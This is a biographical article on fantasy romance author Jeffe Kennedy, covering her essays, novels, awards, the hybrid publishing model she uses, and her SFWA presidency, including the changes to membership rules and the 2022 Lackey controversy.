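# Jeffe Kennedy: fantasy romance author and SFWA president

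## Education, essays and first fiction sales

Jeffe Kennedy is an American fantasy romance author who was president of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) from 1 July 2021 to 1 August 2024. According to her official biography, *About Jeffe Kennedy*, she has published 68 titles, most of them epic fantasy romance, and her work has been translated into seven languages. Her career took off with the series The Twelve Kingdoms, which began in 2014. *The Pages of the Mind*, a later novel set in the same world, won a RITA Award, a former annual prize from Romance Writers of America for published romance fiction. During her presidency, SFWA took public positions on generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material after training on large collections of existing work.

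SFWA, founded in 1965, is a US-based nonprofit for professional writers of science fiction, fantasy and related genres. Its name ended in "of America" until 2022. RWA is the US association of romance authors. Kennedy has belonged to both. Each had to decide how much a writer must sell, and on what terms, to count as a professional, and that question was central to much of her early career.

Fantasy romance is fiction whose plot depends on both an invented or magical world and a central love story. Publishers now often market it as romantasy. In *First Cup of Coffee*, Kennedy (2025) quoted an article that names her among the authors whose series came out before anyone had coined that word, when such books were harder to publish. In an April 2022 interview with the ebook distributor Draft2Digital, she described the genre as "epic fantasy with consensual sex and kissing". She also called herself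 a hybrid author, meaning a writer who sells some books to publishing houses and publishes others independently. She said she could not make a living from writing without the independent books.

### Bats and environmental consulting

Kennedy earned a degree in biology and religious studies at Washington University in St. Louis, then studied neurophysiology, the working of nerve cells and circuits, at the University of Wyoming in Laramie. She focused on how bats process sound. She had planned to earn a PhD but left with a master's degree.

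She told HuffPost in 2016 that the work was fascinating but that she was deeply unhappy and didn't know why. At a neuroscience convention, 60,000 people spent a week talking only about their work, and none of them looked happy to her. She burst into tears in front of her adviser at a poster session and fled the building. Afterwards she asked herself what the perfect life would be if she ignored every practical objection, and was surprised that her answer was to be a writer. She told The Nerd Daily in 2025 that she was in her mid-twenties when she made that decision.

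Kennedy told HuffPost that she worked at an environmental consulting firm for eighteen years while she built up her craft and her writing career. The job meant constant travel, at one stage for a week or two of every month. She still held it full time in August 2012, a month after her first novel came out, and answered the questions for Speculative Salon's *Picking the Brain of Romance Fantasy Author Jeffe Kennedy* (2012) on a flight. In 2025 she said she had been making a living from her writing for nearly a decade, which would mean she started doing so around 2016.

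Her writing habits formed around her job. She wrote every day, if only briefly, because she lost momentum on a story after a gap. At home she usually worked for two hours with the internet off, and she normally kept to one project at a time. In a 2011 blog post, she described trying two in one session. She wrote a thousand words of a new novel, then spent the remaining 45 minutes revising another book. On work trips, however, she wrote almost nothing.

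### Essays and poems

Kennedy published short pieces for years before she published a novel. In February 2013 she wrote that she had been a published author for over fifteen years, which would date her first publications to the late 1990s. The biography that accompanies the Speculative Salon interview lists *Redbook*, *Puerto del Sol*, *Wyoming Wildlife*, *Under the Sun* and *Aeon* among the publications that carried her work. She said she could write an essay or a story in a day, but took a long time to learn to hold a whole novel in her head.

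The University of New Mexico Press published her first book, *Wyoming Trucks, True Love, and the Weather Channel*, in March 2004. It contains fifteen personal essays, whose subjects, according to Kennedy, include her environmental work and learning to drive a truck and shoot a rifle. *The Georgia Review* called her "a writer to watch", and *Great Plains Quarterly* described the book as "a lively and thoughtful autobiography". Kennedy chose these quotes for her website, so they may not represent the book's overall reception.

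Two years later, in 2006, the Wyoming Arts Council awarded Kennedy, then living in Laramie, one of its three literature fellowships for fiscal year 2007 (Wyoming Arts Council, 2008). The council was by then giving the fellowships to a single genre each year, and that year's was poetry, so Kennedy, who had published a book of essays, won for her poetry. The judge was the poet Rosemary Daniell. According to wyolitmail's *Fellowship Winners Shine at Bookfest* (2006), the award was worth $3,000, and Kennedy entered five poems under the title "Grooming Lessons". She read from them on 20 October 2006 to about 50 people at a book festival in Casper. One of the poems, "Make-up", ends with her realizing that as an adult she repeats the routine she learned from her mother.

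Kennedy's official biography also lists two honors without dates, the Frank Nelson Doubleday Memorial Award and a fellowship from the Ucross Foundation. The Wyoming Arts Council (2022) describes the award as a prize for the best writing by a woman, intended for Wyoming writers who are not yet widely recognized. The Ucross Foundation runs a competitive residency for writers, composers and visual artists. Kennedy spent two weeks there, where she had a study like a library and staff left lunch outside the door so quietly that she never heard them. She wrote in 2011 that it was the first time her identity and sole purpose had been "entirely about writing".

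The foundation's newsletter, which carries news of former residents, prompted that recollection. Kennedy was not in it because she had sent nothing in, and she wondered on her blog why she hadn't. By then she had a successful erotic novella out and two more stories on the way. She suspected that she would have reported a minor piece of journalism sooner than those, although the novella was selling far better than anything else she had written. Most of the Twitter followers she asked told her to own it, but she was still undecided at the end of the post.

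### *Petals and Thorns*

The novella was *Petals and Thorns*, an erotic version of "Beauty and the Beast" of about 26,000 words. The ebook publisher Loose Id released it on 13 July 2010 under the pen name Jennifer Paris. Kennedy has called it the book that started her career in fiction and erotic romance. It was her first work of fiction published as a separate book and is the earliest fiction sale she has documented. A magazine may have bought a story from her before that, since she was already writing short stories and some of her magazine credits cannot be identified as essays or poems.

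Kennedy had expected little from the book. The cover reached her about a week before release, and she went to the RWA convention two weeks afterwards without thinking to bring any publicity material. She changed her mind when she saw the royalty statements, and she published the figures as they came in, in *Petals & Debates* and neighboring posts. Until October every sale came through Loose Id's own site, with a burst at release and then a decline that she took for the end of the book's run. In November the retailer All Romance eBooks began stocking it and made it a staff pick, and sales jumped. She earned about 20 cents less per copy there but thought the extra traffic well worth it. In December another retailer, Fictionwise, accounted for 86% of her reported sales, though she guessed that this figure covered several months.

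By the following April, the novella had sold more copies than the University of New Mexico Press had ever printed of her essays. Kennedy noted this after a costume-shop owner who was introducing her to a friend asked for reassurance that she wrote "real books, too, not those ebooks".

Over the winter of 2010–11, Kennedy's earnings from *Petals and Thorns* qualified her for RWA's Published Author Network, which was open to members who had earned enough from their books. She enjoyed the irony that a short erotic ebook had qualified her when an essay collection from a university press and two unsold novels had not.

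That same winter she wrote that piracy did not much bother her. Search alerts had shown her sites offering *Petals and Thorns* as a free download, but she sent no takedown letters. She argued that money only stands in for an exchange of energy, and that a reader who loved a pirated copy gave her gratitude in return. She admitted that this view was far easier for someone who had another income and did not yet live on her writing. She objected more strongly to intermediaries deciding what authors could sell. When PayPal told ebook retailers to drop certain kinds of erotica, she called it censorship and closed her account, though it meant mailing checks.

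### Carina Press

Kennedy's next publisher was Carina Press, the digital imprint of the romance house Harlequin. Angela James of Carina called with an offer for the novella *Sapphire* early in 2011, and Kennedy announced the contract a week later, on Mardi Gras. Kennedy also dropped the pen name Jennifer Paris, because James told her that a second author name would need its own social media presence and she did not want to post as someone she described as a cardboard cut-out.

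Carina was a digital-first publisher that released books as ebooks and paid no advance, the sum publishers traditionally pay an author up front against future royalties. In exchange, the author kept a larger share of each sale. In *Topsy-Turvy* and other 2011 posts, Kennedy put the usual ebook royalty at about 35%, compared with 8 to 10% for print. For decades, however, RWA had approved only publishers that paid advances, a rule meant to screen out firms that make their money from their authors. When Harlequin launched an imprint that paid none, RWA withdrew its approval from the whole company. As Kennedy understood it, Harlequin regained approval by legally separating Carina from the rest of the business. Carina was still unapproved when she signed.

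She said she chose it anyway because it had Harlequin's commercial experience behind it and because its editors wanted stories that other publishers found hard to place, ones that were "kind of fantasy, kind of sci fi, kind of sexy". Her full-time salary must also have helped, because unlike an author living on advances, she could wait for royalties.

*Sapphire* came out on 24 October 2011 and opened Facets of Passion, a series of contemporary romances involving BDSM (bondage, dominance and submission). During editing, Kennedy's editor, Deb Nemeth, kept marking phrases that distanced the reader from the heroine's point of view, like "she saw the cat prancing" instead of "the cat pranced". Kennedy realized that she had carried over a habit from personal essays, where she had to step back and watch her own life, into a genre whose readers want to be swept up in the story.

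*Platinum*, about a Charleston gallery owner and a metal artist, followed on 25 February 2013. Carina had already bought the third book, *Ruby*, based on a partial manuscript and a synopsis. In *Ruby Will Be Coming Your Way*, Kennedy (2012) called that sale a milestone because she had never before sold a book she had not yet written. *Ruby* and a fourth title, *Five Golden Rings*, appeared in 2013.

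Carina also accepted *Rogue's Pawn*, the first novel Kennedy wrote, which she had been trying to sell for years, and published it in July 2012. Kennedy had long called it *Obsidian*. Its heroine is a neuroscientist who stumbles into Faerie, discovers that she is a sorceress and bargains for her life by promising a fae lord her firstborn child, which he intends to father. Kennedy told Speculative Salon that the book was slow to sell because it crossed romance, fantasy and urban fantasy. She used to call it an urban fantasy in a non-urban landscape, which annoyed people in the industry. The novelist Catherine Asaro had warned her early on that a career in such books would be like wading through hip-deep snow, and Kennedy told HuffPost that Asaro was right.

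*Rogue's Pawn* became the first volume of A Covenant of Thorns, Kennedy's earliest fantasy romance series, which continued with *Rogue's Possession* (2013) and *Rogue's Paradise* (2014). She later reissued the trilogy, announcing the new edition of *Rogue's Possession* in "The Hybrid Life for Me!" (Kennedy, 2023, *First Cup of Coffee*).

### RWA first, then SFWA

Kennedy, a fantasy writer, told Draft2Digital that she began her career in romance because it was "what I sold first". She had long dreamed of belonging to SFWA, but RWA had lower membership requirements, so she joined RWA first and applied to SFWA as soon as she qualified.

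The rules she described in that interview could explain the delay. SFWA had traditionally admitted writers who placed short fiction in magazines on its approved list, or novelists whose advance was large enough. A book from Carina came with no advance, so it didn't count toward SFWA membership, however well it sold. RWA's author network considered earnings, so an ebook could count.

### Kensington and *Master of the Opera*

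In December 2012 Kennedy's agent, Pam van Hylckama Vlieg, sold two projects within about two weeks to the same editor, Peter Senftleben of Kensington Books. The first was a BDSM retelling of *The Phantom of the Opera* set in Santa Fe, with the working title *Master of the Masks*. Kennedy said in *New Deal Alert!* that it would appear in six installments and launch Kensington's line of electronic serials. The trade announcement gave 2013 as the publication year, but Kensington released the serial in 2014 as *Master of the Opera*, in six "acts" from *Passionate Overture* to *Crescendo*.

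The second sale was The Twelve Kingdoms. The deal included print editions and, as Kennedy stressed to her readers, money up front. Kensington would also classify the books as fantasy. "I am officially a Fantasy Author as well as a romance author," she wrote.

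## The fantasy romance series, their publishers and awards

Kennedy described her genre as "epic fantasy with consensual sex and kissing" while she was president of SFWA, where some people thought a love story spoiled a fantasy. She told Draft2Digital that she had to explain to them that "romance isn't antimatter", meaning that adding it to a fantasy story doesn't cancel out the fantasy.

*The Talon of the Hawk* is the third of Kennedy's Twelve Kingdoms novels. In April 2015, Publishers Weekly called it "a competent romance set in a fantasy world" with very little to satisfy fantasy fans. The reviewer also found the heroine inconsistent and disliked the phrase "fan club" in mock-medieval dialogue. RT Book Reviews, a magazine for romance readers formerly called *Romantic Times*, later named the novel the best fantasy romance of 2015. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because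 Publishers Weekly judged the book as fantasy and RT compared it with other fantasy romances. Readers who came for the magic and politics might well have sided with Publishers Weekly.

Romance readers had the opposite complaint. Kennedy wrote in 2019 that in most years, one judge in RWA's contest marked a fantasy romance of hers as not a romance. She attributed this mainly to rigid ideas of what a romance should be.

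### The Twelve Kingdoms

Kensington published the trilogy in 2014 and 2015. Each novel is about one of the three daughters of High King Uorsin, a tyrant. The first, *The Mark of the Tala*, came out in May 2014. The second, *The Tears of the Rose*, is about Amelia, who had never needed to be more than "a petulant child", according to the review in Publishers Weekly's *Books by Jeffe Kennedy and Complete Book Reviews*. *The Talon of the Hawk* followed in June 2015. Its heroine, Ursula, is the eldest and has trained all her life as a warrior. She comes home from a failed mission to find foreign soldiers in the capital and her father out of control. She escapes with the help of a mercenary captain named Harlan and falls in love with him while traveling to her sisters.

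*The Mark of the Tala* earned a starred review from *Library Journal*, which reviews books for librarians, and a Seal of Excellence from RT. RT also nominated it for Book of the Year and *The Tears of the Rose* for best fantasy romance of 2014, but neither won. *The Talon of the Hawk* did win an RT award, though Kennedy could tell only her family for about seven weeks, until she announced it in March 2016. She celebrated with a tattoo of Ursula's sword.

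### The Uncharted Realms and the RITA

The Uncharted Realms continues the story in the same world, where magic has broken loose and the landscape moves. Its first volume, *The Pages of the Mind* (Kensington, 2016), sends a shy librarian, Dafne Mailloux, on a diplomatic mission to a foreign king, Nakoa KauPo. In the second, *The Edge of the Blade* (Kensington), a warrior named Jepp goes as an envoy to patriarchal Dasnaria and resists her attraction to one of its generals. *The Shift of the Tide* and *The Arrows of the Heart* came next. *The Fate of the Tala* closed the series in February 2020, and a short novel, *The Lost Princess Returns*, serves as an epilogue.

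*The Pages of the Mind* was nominated for RT's 2016 fantasy romance award, but Grace Draven's *Eidolon* won, according to Locus' *2016 RT Awards Winners* (2017). Kennedy and Draven also shared a volume, *For Crown and Kingdom*, with one novella by each. *Library Journal* included the volume in its list of the best books of 2016, among genre fiction first released as ebooks. In Kennedy's novella, "The Crown of the Queen", set after *The Talon of the Hawk*, Dafne helps secure the new queen's throne. The blurb for the novella's separate edition, as printed by Mondadori Store, attributes the honor to that novella alone, but the magazine chose the two-author volume.

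Romance Writers of America (RWA) gave *The Pages of the Mind* its 2017 RITA Award for Paranormal Romance in Orlando on 27 July 2017. RWA's winners' announcement (Romance Writers of America, 2017) and Library Journal's *Romance Conference Presents Lovely RITAs* (2017) both list the book in that category. Kennedy explained to her readers that the category, which may sound odd for a book about a librarian on a diplomatic mission, covered basically any science fiction or fantasy story with a romance in it. The contest had thirteen categories and accepted up to 2,000 entries. Locus' *2017 RWA Awards Finalists* (2017) lists seven other finalists in Kennedy's category, including two self-published books and J.R. Ward's *The Beast*, which had won RT's paranormal romance award.

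Kennedy (2017) published the RITA contest scores for two of her books in *The RITA Award Is It Worth Entering*. Five judges scored each entry from 1.0 to 10.0, and RWA dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the other three. *The Pages of the Mind* got 8.2, 9.8, 9.5, 9.0 and 9.9, for a final score of 9.43. *The Edge of the Blade* got 9.7, 3.3, 5.9, 9.0 and 8.8, for a final score of 7.9. Kennedy wondered if its pansexual heroine had put off the two low scorers, but said they might also have thought the book was badly written, "which is fair".

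Kennedy had been entering since 2009, but this book was her first finalist. She had higher hopes for *The Mark of the Tala*, which one judge had marked as not a romance. The scores support her advice to ignore anyone who says to enter only your best book, at least insofar as she had misjudged which of hers was best.

Kennedy couldn't say how the RITA affected her sales, because traditionally published authors don't see live sales figures. She thought sales had risen, probably by a lot, since readers kept telling her they had picked up the book because of the award. The effect on her standing was clearer. SFWA writers who had nothing to do with romance mentioned the RITA to her with admiration. She had recently signed a three-book deal with St. Martin's Press, and the day after the ceremony its publisher, Jennifer Enderlin, told Kennedy she had emailed her own superiors to tell them their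 new author had just won a RITA.

Two years later she was a finalist again, in the novella category, with "The Dragons of Summer". In the story, Harlan, by now the unofficial consort of the High Queen, has to choose between vows to two women. It first appeared in *Seasons of Sorcery*, an anthology of four fantasy romances, and Kennedy issued it separately in April 2019. Kennedy (2019) reported in *The RITA® Award* that the novella averaged just over 9, although one judge had scored it 4.5 points below the next lowest score. *The Arrows of the Heart*, which she entered the same year, averaged 8.3, which put it in the top quarter of its category but not in the finals. A judge again marked it as not a romance.

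Kennedy won two awards for these series, the 2015 RT award and the 2017 RITA. Her biography also calls her a two-time RITA finalist, which fits the 2017 and 2019 contests if that count includes the year she won. *The Pages of the Mind* and *The Edge of the Blade* were finalists for the 2017 PRISM, a prize for fantasy and paranormal romance, but neither is listed as a winner.

### Dasnaria, Calanthe and the Dark Wizard

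The Chronicles of Dasnaria, a trilogy that Rebel Base Books began publishing in 2018, returns to the country Jepp visits and tells the story of Jenna, a sheltered young woman whose mother has promised to make her a queen. Her family marries her to a man who turns out to be a monster. In *The Arrows of the Heart*, Kennedy warned romance readers that he was not a hero in disguise or a villain awaiting redemption, and that the first book had no romance "AT ALL". The second book, *Exile of the Seas*, came out on 4 September 2018. Kennedy's biography calls the trilogy high fantasy, while it describes most of her other series as romantasy or fantasy romance. The high fantasy label fits because her own definition of fantasy romance requires a love story, and this trilogy starts without one.

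Kennedy began Sorcerous Moons in 2016 and published it herself from the start, under the name Brightlynx Publishing. The series has six novels, from *Lonen's War* to *Lonen's Reign*. She also wrote contemporary romances without magic, including the Falling Under trilogy, which Carina published in 2014 and 2015, and the later series Missed Connections.

St. Martin's published The Forgotten Empires in three books: *The Orchid Throne* in September 2019, *The Fiery Crown* in May 2020 and *The Promised Queen* in May 2021. The heroine, Queen Euthalia, is emotionally reserved and uses her political brilliance to keep her magical island, Calanthe, untouched. Publishers Weekly again gave a lukewarm review, writing that *The Orchid Throne* "meanders through pleasant territory" and never gets off the ground.

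Kennedy then started two series of her own at about the same time. Heirs of Magic is an epic fantasy romance that opens with *The Long Night of the Crystalline Moon* and ends with *The Long Night of the Radiant Star*. Bonds of Magic is darker. It begins with *Dark Wizard*, in which a wizard frees a desperate woman from a tower, and continues in *Bright Familiar* and *Grey Magic*. Two more series, Renegades of Magic and Warriors of Magic, carry the story up to *Magic Reborn*, in which newly opened archives threaten the Convocation, the ruling order of wizards.

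These books have won no prizes, but they found readers. Shortly before the fourth volume came out, Kennedy noted in *Circles of Community* that *Dark Wizard* had passed 500 ratings on Amazon, with an average of 4.3. Ratings like these come mostly from people who chose to read the book, so they are better evidence of its following than of how Publishers Weekly would have reviewed it.

### Making a living from both kinds of publishing

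By 2022 Kennedy had sold books to Carina, Kensington, Rebel Base and St. Martin's, and had self-published Sorcerous Moons, Heirs of Magic and the Dark Wizard books. That year she told Draft2Digital that she could not make a living from writing without her self-published books. She predicted that nearly all authors would end up independent or hybrid, because they could not make a living through a publishing house unless they "hit the jackpot". Kennedy (2020) had estimated in *The Freedom of Being a Hybrid Author* that the balance between traditional and independent publishing shifted from year to year but evened out to 50/50.

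A publisher paid the production costs and supplied a team, and she highly praised her team at St. Martin's. Independent publishing brought in money every month and let her choose her own covers, prices and deadlines. It also let her discount the first book of a series to draw readers into the rest, which she said her publishers would not do.

Self-publishing was also a second job, which Kennedy compared in 2023 to running "a small, highly exclusive publishing company". She estimated that she spent at least as much time on business as on writing, and possibly three times as much. No publisher would buy *Shooting Star*, her romance about a rock star, so she published it herself. It got good reviews but never sold well, and she wrote that traditional publishers had "predicted well".

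In the spring of 2019 she offered a theory, without figures, of why authors she knew were going back to day jobs. Self-publishing had flooded the market with cheap books, especially romance. Publishers' profits on romance fell, and they offered even bestselling authors worse terms. Those authors self-published to make up the loss, adding still more books that had to be priced low. Total earnings might be rising, she thought, while many individual authors earned less, including some who had done very well from self-publishing early on. Her theory explains why someone with a St. Martin's contract would still want a publishing business of her own.

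She responded by relying less on retailers. That same spring she opened a store on her website, where she kept the 30% or more that a site like Amazon would have taken. Readers had to load the files onto their devices themselves. In *Beyond Book Sales*, Kennedy also lists income from coaching, workshops, articles, YouTube and the membership site Patreon.

Kennedy can republish only the books whose rights she holds. In June 2025 she said she had recovered the rights to all ten of her Carina titles and republished them. Kensington still held the rights it had bought to The Twelve Kingdoms and The Uncharted Realms, the novels that made her name, so she could not reprice or repackage them. Under her contract, she would regain those rights only if sales fell below a certain level. The books still sold "middlingly well", so she doubted that she would ever get them back.

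Romance Wiki's *Jeffe Kennedy*, a biography written while Kennedy was SFWA president, credits her with 64 published fiction titles. AbeBooks' *Jeffe Kennedy* gives "over 65" as of shortly before July 2025, and her own site gave 68 by January 2026. She has since released several more books, including two in a new series about smugglers of magical pixie dust.

### Jennifer K. Lambert

Kennedy made her largest documented deal under a new name, Jennifer K. Lambert, selling two books to Ali Fisher at Bramble, the romance imprint of the science fiction and fantasy publisher Tor. According to the deal notice on Kennedy's website, the price was six figures and the sale was a pre-empt, meaning that Tor's offer was good enough for her agent, Sarah Younger, to accept without holding an auction. Publishers in Italy and Russia bought translation rights.

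Bramble released the first book, *Never the Roses*, on 8 July 2025. Oneira, the most powerful sorceress in the world, has retired from fighting other people's wars and is waiting to die. Out of curiosity, she visits the greatest library in existence, which belongs to her rival Stearanos, and steals a book. The two begin to write to each other, and then their warring kingdoms call on them for help. The novel entered the *USA Today* bestseller list at number 29, according to the author's note on Allstora's page for *Among the Thorns*.

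The pitch to Tor had described *Among the Thorns* as a cross between *This Is How You Lose the Time War*, a science fiction romance told partly in letters, and Patricia McKillip's fantasy *The Forgotten Beasts of Eld*. The British publisher, Pan Macmillan, quotes the science fiction novelist Connie Willis on its page for the book, calling Lambert's work "both ethereal and sensuous". Authors' endorsements are advertising, but this one shows a publisher using a science fiction writer to sell Kennedy's romance, a decade after her publishers had been unsure where to shelve her books.

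*Among the Thorns*, the second book, takes place in the same world. Bramble published it in the United States on 14 July 2026, a week later than Kennedy's site had first announced. Rose, a star student about to graduate, believes she is the only dream sorceress of her generation. Thorn has the same gift but has grown up alone in a cottage behind an enchanted rose hedge. Her guardian has her read the histories of valuables by touch, to raise their resale price. In the opening chapter, excerpted in Reactor's *Read an Excerpt From Among the Thorns by Jennifer K. Lambert* (2026), Thorn learns from a children's primer on runes by Stearanos that her guardian has lied to her about how magic works.

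Early reviews were favorable, with reservations. Visionary Druid's *Review of Jennifer K. Lambert's "AMONG THE THORNS"* (2026), posted three months before publication, gave the book 4.5, presumably out of 5. Serena (2026), in *Serena's Review*, liked it less than *Never the Roses*, finding the prose simpler and the pace perhaps too slow, and never felt drawn into the story. She enjoyed the two heroines and thought the quiet approach set both Lambert books apart from a genre that tends to rely on feisty heroines, banter and fast action. Two blog reviews are too few to show how readers received the book. Kennedy has since sold another novel as Lambert, a dark fantasy romance inspired by *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*.

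## SFWA board service, presidency and resignation

Kennedy wrote many of these books while helping to run SFWA. She told Draft2Digital that her family had a strong volunteer ethic and that she had always served on boards. After she joined SFWA, she got to know its established members in a chat room, and one of them, the former president Michael Capobianco, encouraged her to run for the board. She served two terms as a director-at-large, an elected board member without a specific office, from 2017 to 2021. In the election for her second term, eleven candidates ran for three seats, according to SFWA's *2019 Officer Election Results* (2019).

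Mary Robinette Kowal, who became president in that election, later asked Kennedy to run as her successor. Kennedy said the idea was mostly to continue work begun under Kowal and Kowal's predecessor, Cat Rambo. SFWA announced on 26 April 2021 that Kennedy had won, and she took office on 1 July for a two-year term. Her second term began on 1 July 2023. It is unclear whether anyone ran against her either time. The 2019 results marked Kowal as unopposed and named the losing candidates for other seats, but SFWA's *2021 Officer Election Results* (2021) lists only the winners, as does SFWA's later announcement (2023).

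SFWA's board consists entirely of volunteers. Kennedy had heard that a writer who serves as president writes one fewer book a year. She doubted that this could be true of both people who write ten books a year and people who write one a decade, but she paid her bills by writing and didn't want to lose even one book. In April 2022, nine months into her presidency, she said the job had already affected her output, but it was too early to tell how much.

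### Who counts as a professional writer

SFWA rewrote the membership requirements that had once kept Kennedy out several times, both before and during her years on the board.

Until May 2014, a fiction writer typically qualified for active SFWA membership by selling either three short stories to approved magazines, at five cents a word or more and for at least $250 in total, or one book to an approved publisher for at least $2,000. Self-published books did not count, regardless of their earnings.

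Under president Steven Gould, SFWA dropped that exclusion two years before Kennedy joined the board. Members voted six to one to admit self-published and small-press authors from 1 March 2015, according to Writer Beware's *SFWA Opens to Self-Published Authors* (2015). To qualify, these authors needed to have earned $3,000 from a novel, or been paid six cents a word for 10,000 words of short fiction. In a statement quoted by Readers Entertainment (2015), Gould said that professional writers "get paid a decent amount for what they write" and that for five years the old standards had missed some of the ways to earn it. Kennedy recalled a lot of wrangling over the dollar amount, especially with members who had always worked with publishers and didn't understand how self-publishing income worked.

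SFWA next admitted game writers, under Rambo. It confirmed the members' vote on 14 May 2016, according to Locus' *2016 SFWA Election Results* (2016), and opened applications that August. Kennedy told Draft2Digital that this happened in her first couple of years on the board, but it was the year before she joined.

The new rules fitted games badly. Francis (2016) explained in *Game writers now able to join Science Fiction & Fantasy Writers* that they called for a word count, although a game's text is rarely in one document. A writer without a word count could qualify with $3,000 from a full-length game, but only if it credited no more than two writers. Studios often employ whole teams, and SFWA at first refused to count salaried work. Several writers at BioWare, the studio behind *Mass Effect*, objected that this ruled out their extensive science fiction writing.

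SFWA had excluded comics writers for longer. Members had voted against admitting them almost thirty years before the board planned a new referendum, according to File 770's *SFWA Plans Bylaws Revisions*. SFWA had admitted them by early 2022, but word counts were also a problem for them because a graphic novel may contain very few words. Kennedy said some members still thought only prose should count.

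By then the requirements were several pages long. SFWA's *In Effect Until 3/23/2022* sets different minimum rates for stories sold in different years, gives co-authors half credit and lists dozens of approved publishers and magazines, often with dates. Harlequin, for example, qualified except for books contracted during six months in 2009 and 2010. Authors of flash fiction, or very short stories, complained to the board that they had earned enough to qualify but couldn't reach the required word count.

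The board found a simpler test under Kowal, while Kennedy was a director-at-large. Kennedy said they set aside about four hours for the problem and solved it within the first half hour. They would consider only how much money a writer's whole catalog had made, in any medium. She wanted a rule that would cover even future formats such as holographic stories. Members approved the change to the bylaws in the winter of 2021–22, when Kennedy was president, and the new requirements took effect in March. In the announcement by SFWA (2022), she credited "the work of past administrations".

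A writer now needs $1,000 in total earnings from science fiction, fantasy or related genres for full membership, which includes a vote in board elections. Associate membership requires $100. Co-authors count their own share, and applicants attest to their earnings in an affidavit. Kennedy said that $100 made by selling books from the trunk of a car at the county fair would count.

Suppose an author self-published a 26,000-word fantasy novella, the length of *Petals and Thorns*, in 2020 and earned $1,200 from it over two years. Under the old rules, the author would not have qualified for full membership, because the novel route required 40,000 words and the short fiction route required three works. Even associate membership required eight cents a word, or $2,080 for a work of that length. Under the new rules, which require $1,000 in earnings, the author qualifies for full membership.

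The change made full membership harder to reach for some short-story writers and easier for novelists. Three stories totaling 10,000 words, sold at eight cents a word, earn $800, which was enough under the old rules but is $200 short under the new ones. The threshold for a novel fell from $3,000 to $1,000. None of these sums is enough to live on. Kennedy made a similar point about the eight-cent rate, which she said SFWA had begun to call the *minimum* professional rate so that people wouldn't mistake it for a living wage. By SFWA's definition, then, a professional is someone who has earned a modest amount from readers or publishers, and many such writers also need another job.

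Kennedy was struck by how many people responded to the 2022 rules by saying that SFWA was now letting in self-published authors, which it had been doing for seven years. During the Draft2Digital interview, a listener wrote that SFWA had been "outright vindictive and cruel to indie authors" and asked why that would change. Kennedy conceded that some members still sneered at self-publishing, but said that independent authors were joining in growing numbers and would "basically infiltrate and take over".

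Kennedy was also the board's liaison to SFWA's committee for independent authors. Its chair, J. Scott Coatsworth, said the committee had replaced "self-publication" in its name with "independent authors" because the older term reminded people of vanity presses, which charge writers to publish their work. The committee was about to pilot a program to help older authors and authors with disabilities get their books into print.

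Locus' *SFWA 2023 Election Results and Membership Eligibility Changes* (2023) reported that full members voted that year to accept poetry and translated works as well, overturning older referendums that had excluded them. The thresholds have not changed since 2022. SFWA's *Membership Requirements* still mention an affidavit, but SFWA now also asks applicants for evidence such as a bank statement or an Amazon sales report.

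### A new name and the Disney campaign

In November 2021, four months into Kennedy's presidency, the board voted to replace "of America" in SFWA's name with "Association". More than a quarter of the members lived and worked outside the United States, and many of them had told the board that the old name needlessly excluded them, according to Locus' *SFWA to Change Name* (2022). Kennedy said that SFWA had discussed the idea for a very long time. The legal work of reincorporating had held up the change until somebody suggested keeping the corporation and registering a second name to do business under.

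The filing had gone through by 30 June 2022, when SFWA published *Introducing the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association* (2022). "At last our name reflects our mission," Kennedy said in it. The organization's legal name is still Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America, Inc. SFWA reported over 2,100 members in March and over 2,300 at the end of June. The new earnings rule, introduced between those dates, may explain some of the growth.

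Kennedy inherited from Kowal Disney Must Pay, a campaign over unpaid royalties that grew out of a complaint by the novelist Alan Dean Foster. In her farewell letter to members, Kowal wrote that SFWA had resolved Foster's complaint but that more than twenty other writers, with over a hundred titles between them, had similar problems. Kowal stayed on the task force that several organizations had set up, and Monica Valentinelli became the SFWA board's liaison to it.

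The campaign was still going in April 2022, when Kennedy cited it as a reason for writers to band together. "Disney doesn't listen to one person," she said, adding that, to be fair, it didn't really listen to SFWA either. SFWA's statements on generative AI during her presidency also concerned authors' rights.

### The removal of Mercedes Lackey

One dispute during Kennedy's presidency, which began on a panel about the kind of fiction she writes, reached Fox News. On 4 November 2021, SFWA had named the fantasy novelist Mercedes Lackey its next Grand Master, its highest honor. Within two weeks, the board had to respond to comments Lackey had made in 2003 and 2017 about writing trans characters and using people's chosen pronouns. Locus' *SFWA and Lackey Statements* (2021) quotes the board as recognizing that the comments had "caused harm to the trans community", though Lackey kept the honor.

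SFWA celebrated Lackey at the online Nebula Conference on Saturday 21 May 2022. The same day, on a panel called "Romancing Sci-Fi & Fantasy", she praised the work of Samuel R. Delany, a Black science fiction writer and fellow Grand Master, and referred to him as "colored". On Sunday the board removed her from the conference and her remaining panels.

The board explained its decision in a collective statement, which File 770's *Mercedes Lackey Removed from the Nebula Conference* reproduces in full. It said Lackey had broken SFWA's moderation policy by using a racial slur. The policy forbids derogatory or offensive statements "even as a joke" and applies to people at every stage of their careers. The board apologized to those who had heard the remark and blocked access to the recording. It offered the other panelists a choice between an edited recording and a new panel.

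Delany did not consider the word offensive, Fox News reported. Lackey's husband, Larry Dixon, wrote on Twitter that SFWA had banned him too, for something he hadn't said on a panel he wasn't on. Many commenters at File 770 and Locus thought the word was outdated but not a slur, and that a quiet correction would have been enough. Others complained that the statement mentioned a racial slur without giving the word, which had led some people to imagine something much worse. One commenter called that close to defamatory.

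The writer K. Tempest Bradford defended the board. In a post excerpted in File 770's *Pixel Scroll 5/23/22 Cosplaying And Straying In Pixel Scroll Land* (2022), Bradford argued that Delany could speak only for himself and that other Black people might well be upset to hear an older white woman use the word at a major public event. Jen Brown, who had described the incident on Twitter, said people were harassing her for it.

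Bradford's argument answers the point about Delany, since the policy protects everyone present, but not the complaint about the wording. The board could have said which word Lackey used and that she had used it in praise, which would have let readers judge whether the penalty was proportionate. The statement came from the whole board, so it isn't evidence of what Kennedy personally thought.

### The 2024 resignations

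SFWA's executive director gave 90 days' notice on 30 June 2024. According to the publishing journalist Jane Friedman, SFWA soon locked the director out of her email and work accounts, and two other paid staff members then left. Deputy executive director Terra LeMay was among those who resigned, according to Book and Film Globe's *As the SFWA Teeters, Fans Worry About the Future of the Community*, which cited File 770.

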